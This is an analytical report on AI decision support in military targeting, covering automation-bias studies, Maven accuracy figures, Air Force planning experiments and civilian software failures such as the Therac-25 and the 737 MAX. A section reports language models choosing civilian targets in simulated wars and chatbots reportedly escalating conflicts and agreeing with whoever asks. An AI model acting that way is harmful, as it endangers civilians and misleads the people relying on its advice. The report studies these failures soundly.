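*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who did command exercises for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

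The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the second change suggests that they were undecided after the first recommendation. The researchers recommend presenting competing considerations together. A targeting screen, for example, could show the evidence that a building is civilian beside the evidence that it is military.

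### Explanations, confidence, training and delay

Explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information removed the gap in approval between recommendations from humans and those from software. This is an improvement if the recommendations are sound, but if they are wrong, presenting them more persuasively may lead to more mistaken strikes.

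Other evidence on explanations is mixed. In an experiment at the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when AI recommendations were easier to explain, although self-described experts used the more sophisticated software only reluctantly. But the medical education review reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs get people to verify the output themselves.

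Whether a reviewer catches an error probably depends most on the content of the explanation. She cannot test a statement like "This man resembles known fighters." If she reads "This phone was at the house at 02:10, but the last voice match was nine days ago," she can see that someone else may now have the phone, and she can ask for a new recording.

Evidence about the effect of stated confidence comes mainly from the aircraft experiments, which described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. West Point cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with an untested one. The advice was equally likely to be wrong under both descriptions, so the cadets' extra trust was misplaced, though it would have been reasonable if the description had been true. In the earlier nine-country survey, people with little general trust in AI paid less attention to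 the description. Neither study gave each answer its own confidence score, as targeting software often does, so neither shows whether an analyst would treat a score of 0.91 differently from one of 0.99.

Training looks promising, but none of these studies isolated its effect. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. In the nine-country survey, among people who lacked confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from language models when they also learn how AI works. A course that teaches general trust in AI could lead people to accept more correct advice and more wrong advice,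 so armies need to measure both.

Hurried people check less, so a forced delay may help, but it is more useful if new information arrives in that time, as it probably would have before the 2003 Tornado shootdown, or if someone goes to look for it. Holbrook's participants could look at the returned image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol, so more time did not help, and most still deferred to the robot. Greipl thinks time limits and similar rules may reduce the danger but are unlikely to be sufficient.

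### Safeguard or formality

Supporters of human approval see it as the main protection against a machine's mistakes. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes how Israel's Intelligence Directorate requires a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. Only a commander can then decide to use force. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues more broadly that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which increases the value of good data and clear human judgement.

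This position has support. People can notice things that designers never thought of, and the Australian cadets ignored false labels when they could see what a stranger was holding. A court also has someone to question when a person makes the decision.

Critics reply that the person who approves a target may have little left to decide. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes AI as moving parts of human judgement deeper into the system. Dickerson calls a human whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure", and thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight because it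 creates confidence without control.

Dickerson's last claim is too strong as a general rule. If 100 targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong, even a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors removes 30 of them. Dickerson's conclusion would hold if commanders, reassured by the review, lowered the threshold or accepted many more nominations. At the same error rate, a list of 2,000 would still contain 140 wrong targets after a 30% review, compared with 100 on the original list without review.

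Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system shows how human approval can obscure an earlier decision. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, commanders made the most important choice when they set that level, before any reviewer saw a name, and a reviewer could follow the rules carefully and still approve many civilians as targets.

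In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) warn against including a human decision-maker in name only. They ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are criminally responsible when AI leads people to a mistaken strike. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing orders tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not with an individual operator's automation bias.

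Whether human approval is a safeguard depends on how each unit carries it out. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, time to use it and the authority to refuse without being punished. Rejection rates would be a partial test of whether reviewers catch errors. If 10% of target nominations are wrong and reviewers reject only 5% of all nominations, they catch at most half of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. If they reject 15%, they might be catching every error or none, and finding out would require checking both the rejected and the approved nominations.

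## How often the systems are wrong

Rejection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many nominations were wrong before anyone reviewed them. Only a few such figures are public for military systems. Most are several years old, and they measure different things, such as objects found in images, plans that would work, or civilians killed.

### Maven's recognition accuracy

The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the figures came from tests, the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and Maven's training data emphasised deserts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*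 (Livingstone, 2026) still uses these figures, which suggests the Pentagon has released nothing newer.

"Right about 60% of the time" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 real vehicles and missed 40, which leaves the number of false alarms unknown. It could also mean that 60 of every 100 boxes it drew were around the right kind of object and 40 were false alarms, which leaves the number of misses unknown. An officer who fears hitting the wrong truck needs to know the share of boxes that were correct, while one who fears a hidden missile launcher needs to know the share of real objects found. The comparison with humans is also incomplete, because the published figures don't show how well the analysts did in bad weather.

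Older figures come mostly from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. Two reviews, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and *Point, click, destroy*, brought them to a wider audience, as did Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

| Setting | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30% accurate, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
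| Early use, starting in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| The same models in the Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |

People in the Afghan images stood against dusty yellow ground, while those in the Philippines stood against green jungle. Maven's models had trouble with this difference, and later with snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A single accuracy figure therefore applies only to the mix of places and seasons in which it was measured.

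In an NPR interview carried in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said that algorithms tend to become less accurate over time, which she called algorithmic drift. The term is slightly misleading, because an unchanged recognition model keeps giving the same answer to the same image. Its accuracy falls because the vehicles, camouflage and landscape change. Retraining can raise it again. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how US staff gathered new satellite images after Russia invaded Ukraine and had the models retrained overnight on images of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. Today's Maven may therefore be much better than the version that scored 60%, but outsiders have no figure to confirm it.

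The most recent estimate comes from Ihor Matviyuk, a developer in Ukraine whose company builds semi-autonomous drones. In a March 2026 Military Times article, he said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was speaking from experience, not reporting a test, and his drones are weapons rather than decision-support software. He thought the technology worked well in large offensives against targets that were not hidden, which may describe Iran's fixed bases better than the Ukrainian front.

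### Ninety per cent confident, 25% right

In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition AI that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions. Its confidence score was 90%, so an analyst who trusted the score would have expected 10 errors in every 100 detections instead of about 75.

"It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. He blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data, not the algorithm. New data might fix the fault, but knowing the cause would not have helped an analyst using the system that day. A low confidence score would at least have given the analyst a reason to look again.

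This was one experimental program five years ago, so the 25% figure is not a guide to current systems. But the test shows that confidence scores can be badly wrong when conditions change, and that an army has to check them against actual results in each new setting before anyone relies on them.

### Machine-made and human-made plans

The strongest evidence in AI's favour concerns planning. In 2025 the Air Force ran the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in which AI tools and military staff worked on the same kinds of problem.

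In the second experiment, staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the general who announced the result warned that not all the AI plans would work and said humans would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

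The official account is more favourable. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as humans after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true, because human planners also produce plans that would fail. In one case, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw accounted for at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. A software team can remove such a flaw everywhere at once, which is not possible with a bad habit that many human planners share.

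Systems that generate solutions quickly also give officers more to check. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, an officer would still face about 90 invalid solutions for each problem. If 90% were valid, there would be about 30.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The organisers watched for invented facts in the AI's output and observed none.

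Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems that combined air, sea, space and electronic warfare, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Most participants knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The data were unclassified approximations of what staff normally use. The company behind the 97% tool also reworked every spreadsheet in the briefing package and translated the written guidance into a form its software could process. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

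The best tool scored 97%, and the Air Force has not published the scores of the others. Comparing the best of several programs with typical human performance favours the programs. The simulation did not include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand.

Still, the caveats don't explain the whole gap. The staff and the software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions, and much of the staff's failure came from forgetting or misremembering them under pressure. Planners in wartime also face unfamiliar problems with little time. When a task has clear rules and reliable data, a tool that stores every weapon's range has an advantage.

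This kind of test does not check whether a plan rests on true information, because the participants had no reason to question the briefing package. A plan to strike the school hit in the Minab strike could have counted as viable and tactically valid if it used a suitable missile, stayed within the missile's range and met the commander's intent.

Results from 2026 so far add little about accuracy. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that, after an experiment in May, Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions, but data analysis was continuing. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes the next experiment, from which officials highlighted findings on workload and how well Air Force and Space Force staff worked together.

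### Language models choosing targets

A workable plan can still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models' plans were lawful, using 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world. The models played countries at war and chose what to attack over many turns. They were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, all since superseded.

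All three models chose civilian targets, which breaches the rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

Drinkall also scored the simulated civilian casualties of the strikes the models were willing to make. The mean score was 28.4 for LLaMA 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Overall, the mean rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-turn test would miss this increase.

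These figures describe which targets the models chose, so they are not error rates in the same sense as Maven's 60%. A model that chooses to bomb a water plant may have identified it correctly. Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against objectively correct answers, or to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The study compares the models only with one another, so it can't show whether officers facing the same crises would have chosen fewer civilian targets.

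The large difference between models is the most useful finding for a buyer. Two products that summarise reports equally well may differ fourfold in how often they propose an unlawful strike, so an army that replaces one with the other changes that risk even if its own rules stay the same. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven with another model, but Claude was not among the three models Drinkall tested.

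Changing a model's instructions can also change how it behaves. In the NPR interview that Texas Public Radio carried, Manson said that research has found chatbots inclined to escalate conflicts and to agree with whoever is asking. In response, some Pentagon staff have added instructions that make the model check its answer for escalation. They told her this works rather well, but she thought it needed continual testing. Drinkall's method could test newer models with and without the added instructions.

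### Claims that AI saves lives

Supporters of Maven argue that better recognition will reduce civilian deaths. One member of its team wrote that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Another, who saw US forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. This is false as a general rule, because Maven did worse than human analysts in the tests published in 2024. Kraus, who reports both claims, thinks AI can save lives by spotting civilians quickly but considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

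Some individual cases support the argument. US forces were once about to target a man who turned out to be a farmer crossing a field. They called off the strike in time, but the humans took about 40 seconds to notice that a farmer was there, while the AI had detected him very quickly. In another case, an algorithm monitoring a raid detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

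Maven's ability to detect what human observers miss can also add to the harm. In 2019, as US special forces attacked the compound in Syria of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the vehicle as one carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and their friend Barakat survived but lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

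If Shabibi is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was identifying its passengers as enemies, which a vehicle detector cannot do. If Maven had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the three men might have driven home.

Cases like these show what can happen but not how often. To know whether Maven saves more people than it endangers, someone would have to count incidents like those involving the farmers and the olive-press workers over many operations.

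### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's November 2026 study for Airwars attempts such a count for Somalia. It compares US strikes there in the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The Intercept published its version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The rates below are calculated from the main figures, as summarised by Bot Mutiny.

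| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

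The change in the rate per strike could partly be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine harmful strikes. If the true share had been one in five all along, a two-year period with 64 strikes would have produced nine or fewer harmful strikes about 15% of the time. The number of deaths varies even more, because a single strike can kill many people.

US policy also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces there had needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military used private contractors more, too.

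Looser rules could produce the whole pattern without any AI. Suppose nine of the 64 strikes that the old rules would have allowed still harmed civilians, and the new rules added 89 riskier strikes, of which 22, about a quarter, harmed civilians. Then 31 of the 153 strikes, about one in five, would have harmed civilians even if analysts were exactly as accurate as before.

It is also unclear how much the strikes involved AI. According to Kraus, the first special operations troops to receive Maven's software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, and they began to use it again only after a contractor came to help. The "after" period therefore includes strikes made while the software was disconnected. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

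The study does weaken the opposite claim, that Maven made strikes much safer for civilians. A large improvement might have shown up in the rate per strike, but there is no sign of one. The same policy change could still have hidden a modest benefit.

Maven may also have affected the number of deaths by increasing the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. That effect could be larger today. Language models raised the number of targets Maven can process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). If 10% of the targets were wrong at the old pace and improvements cut that to 4%, the number of wrong targets would still double, from 100 to 200 a day. The error rate would have to fall to 2% to keep the number at 100.

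### What developers say about reliability

Developers' public statements contain few numbers. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about the Somalia findings, a spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians, and that the US military could now win wars in a "responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". The reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, includes no error rate to support the claim of precision.

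Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from 2017 to 2021, said other people thought its early AI wasn't good enough. He argued that the AI would improve and that the military should build the surrounding system in the meantime.

Anthropic made reliability part of its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. In the interview with Bateman, Manson says that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew a line at fully autonomous weapons because language models were not ready for them and needed more testing. He also drew a line at mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon replied that it does not carry out such surveillance and that it has a policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The negotiations depended partly on the word "appropriate".

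Amodei's objection is significant because Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as dependable, but the objection concerned weapons that act without human approval. Anthropic had sought classified work early and did not object to Claude helping staff plan strikes. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the company had also applied unsuccessfully to join a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Its position therefore implies that it trusted Claude as long as a human approved the action, but does not indicate how often it expected Claude to be wrong.

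Anthropic may not have known how well its model performed in military use. Manson found that nobody outside the military can see everything it does with a company's tools on classified networks. A developer can run its own tests on a model, but without records from the field it can't tell whether the model performs as well there.

Air Force Times reports Matviyuk's view that an AI system cannot be more dependable than the people who build it, supply its data and supervise it. The bad training data in the 2021 Air Force test fits this view well. The third DASH experiment fits it less well, because the best tool made far fewer unsound plans than the people it worked beside, though only after its developers had carefully prepared the data.

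### Comparing teams with and without the software

Maven's lower score, 60% against 84% for analysts, would make it useless only if it made the same mistakes as they do. Early versions mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and, once, a cloud for a school bus. An analyst would not confuse a cloud with a bus, because she knows where buses are found. The model only matched patterns in the image to patterns from its training, which had begun with things like wedding cakes and bridal veils.

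Other machine errors came from the way the software handles video. In Somalia, Maven analysed each frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. In video that runs at 30 frames a second, a model that recognises a truck in 80% of frames will leave out the box in six frames every second. Operators found the flickering so distracting that they stopped using the software. Years later, in trials with drone boats, sea spray on the lens could make an algorithm lose track of a ship.

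People and software make different kinds of mistakes. In one of Manson's examples, five people watched a drone feed all day and still missed a lot. People get tired, look at the wrong part of the screen, or forget a figure from the briefing. The software doesn't get tired, but every copy tends to make the same mistake on the same image.

Because analysts and software make different mistakes, software that finds fewer vehicles than the analysts do can still help them. Suppose analysts find 84% of vehicles and the software finds 60%, and their misses are independent. A team that investigates everything either of them finds will miss only 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of vehicles and find about 94%. The team would stay at 84% if the software found only vehicles that the analysts also found, and would reach 100% if it found every vehicle they missed. However, the analysts must also deal with the software's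 false alarms. They can dismiss an obvious error, such as a bus in the sky, at once, but not a civilian truck that looks like a military one.

Analysts can also find fewer vehicles with the software than without it. Suppose they combine their own search with the software's on half the images, but on the other half they are in a hurry and look only where it has drawn a box. They find 94% of vehicles on the first half and at most 60% on the second, so their average is at most 77%, which is lower than the 84% they achieved alone.

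How well the software and the analysts do together depends on how they divide the work as well as on how accurate each is separately. In the decision cycle that Manson studied in 2023 and 2024, people had been involved at six points, and with Maven, computers were replacing them at three. Testing the software by itself would not show whether the people at the remaining points still had the time and information to catch its errors.

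A useful trial would give comparable crews the same scenarios, with only some crews using the system, and count the wrong targets they approved, the real targets they missed and the time they took. The scenarios would need to include some false records, so that crews could fail as staff did at Minab. The published DASH results compare plans made by software with plans made by people. The Army corps's earlier exercises with Maven compared whole teams, but only on output and staffing.

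## How errors spread in medicine, aviation, finance and automated driving

Outsiders have few figures for Maven, but investigators have published detailed accounts of failures in some civilian systems, including how the faulty code worked, what appeared on the screen and when, sometimes to a fraction of a second. The best-documented cases involve a radiotherapy machine, a share-trading program, an airliner, a self-driving test car and a hospital prediction model. In each case, a flaw caused an error that got through a later stage because a check was missing or no longer worked.

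### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with X-rays or an electron beam. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, three of whom died. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated, so little is known about how the maker, AECL of Canada, developed the software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) provides most of the detail, drawn from government documents, letters and testimony in lawsuits.

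A timing flaw caused two of the deaths, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. One part of the program set the beam's operating values, and another moved the turntable into position for X-rays or electrons. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets. If an operator changed "X-ray" to "electron" during that time, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray values. The program did not check that the two matched.

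On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator made this correction quickly. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which it classed as a low-priority pause. It also showed a dose far below the one she had requested. She pressed P to proceed, as she usually did. Dickerson writes in Military Times that operators restarted the machine this way dozens or hundreds of times a day. The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggest he received 16,500 to 25,000, about 90 to 140 times as much.

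AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will by typing fast, which AECL's engineers had not done.

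Two months before the first Tyler accident, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had asked AECL about a patient's burns. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had modified its machines after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. It had claimed these changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burns.

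The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but it only blew fuses because separate protective circuits kept the beam off. In the Therac-25, AECL had relied mainly on software for that protection. Users eventually forced the company to repair the machine, and the US regulator improved its system for reporting faults. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them too.

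### Knight Capital

Old code also badly disrupted a morning's trading at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in its order-routing program. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

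In July 2012 Knight wrote a new feature and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked. When trading opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

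From 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit did not automatically stop trading, and Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to start Power Peg too.

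Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades, and Knight had lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), it also paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the loss.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, much as test data had entered the live missile warning system in 1979. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

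### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to improve its handling when the nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 a false reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

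KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traced the first error to a sensor that had been miscalibrated in a repair shop. The engineer who fitted it did not record the test values that should have revealed the problem. But the faulty sensor brought down the aircraft only because of earlier decisions about MCAS. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", so its engineers did not have to do the detailed analyses that look for single points of failure. In the simulator they tested a stabiliser movement of 0.6°, although MCAS could move it by 2.5° at low speed. They did not test repeated activations because they assumed pilots would correct each one.

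Boeing also assumed, following official guidance, that pilots would respond within 3 seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27° per second, so it moves 0.81° in that time and takes about 9 seconds to move the full 2.5°. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column in under 2 seconds but took 10 seconds to use the switch that moves the stabiliser back. By then the stabiliser had moved about three times as far as it would have in 3 seconds. Releasing the switch also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later. Near the end the crew were pulling with 103 pounds of force and could not hold their altitude.

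An alert that the two sensors disagreed could have helped, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had also met the fault and had taken 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand it. Their captain reported disagreements in speed and altitude but did not mention the stall warning or that he had switched off the automatic trim. A duty manager treated the problem as a routine defect, and the aircraft flew again.

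After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, 135 days after the first. Its later review, FAA (2020), took more than 60,000 staff hours. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per high-angle event, and stops while the pilots still have enough control. The FAA also decided that surviving a foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure.

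The FAA had contributed to the failure it was reviewing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's oversight. Both organisations had suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules needed fixing if a compliant model could crash twice in five months.

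### Uber's test car

Uber relied on a human in much the same way when it tested self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a log of what the software did.

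The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although test operators said they met them routinely. The software changed her label several times, classing her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it wrongly predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new record, it predicted, also wrongly, that she would travel along the next lane.

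The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At 44 miles per hour, the car would cover about 25 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped, so it had to start braking about two seconds before impact. About 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still predicted that what it had classified as a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

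Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber had added a one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The software was also not designed to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking and, the previous autumn, cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

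Uber removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, switched Volvo's braking back on and restored the second operator. In a simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This result is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but the company ran the simulation itself and had designed the changes with this crash in mind. The simulation provides little evidence of how the software would handle other kinds of pedestrian that its designers did not expect.

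### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the hospital-software company Epic released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its main flaws were in the data. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which a researcher called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

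Hospitals commonly install prediction tools like the Epic Sepsis Model without testing them on their own patients. When Michigan researchers tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still raised alerts for 18% of patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays. For every 1,000 stays, the model therefore flagged about 180 and found about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

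In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. This was an outside study of a learning system in real use, a kind of evidence Maven lacks. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model found 60% of the cases it could score. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

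Achieving this required a threshold score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could therefore get far more false alarms or far more misses than it expected. Even with the right threshold, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before blood count results were available. They made up 30% of the cases at Michigan, so the model found only about 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all cases there. The researchers counted sepsis only in patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed did not appear in the results.

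Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model changed the number of deaths, so it is unclear how many patients either version harmed or saved. Healthcare organisations have been slow to adopt the repaired version, and more than 100 were still using the first one in August 2025.

### What carries over to targeting

In both the 737 MAX and the Minab strike, the process relied on one source without comparing it with a second that already existed. The aircraft had another sensor, and an analyst had noted the school in a different intelligence tool. More sensors or databases would not have helped unless software or staff compared their data and acted on any disagreement.

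Reusing code is just as dangerous in military software, as the Patriot case showed. A program's good record applies only to the system in which it was used. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept a software bug harmless, but the same kind of code became dangerous when AECL put it in a machine without those circuits. In the same way, a recognition model may be safe in a headquarters where analysts look at every image but dangerous in one where staff see only a list of coordinates.

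Operators learn to dismiss alarms that rarely matter. The Therac-25 made this worse by showing a massive overdose as a minor pause, and Knight sent its most important warning in a form that staff had no reason to read. Military software could repeat the mistake by giving the same warning for a record that is merely old as for one that conflicts with a newer report. Uber tried to reduce false alarms by delaying the car's reaction, which shows that reducing them can make a system miss more real hazards.

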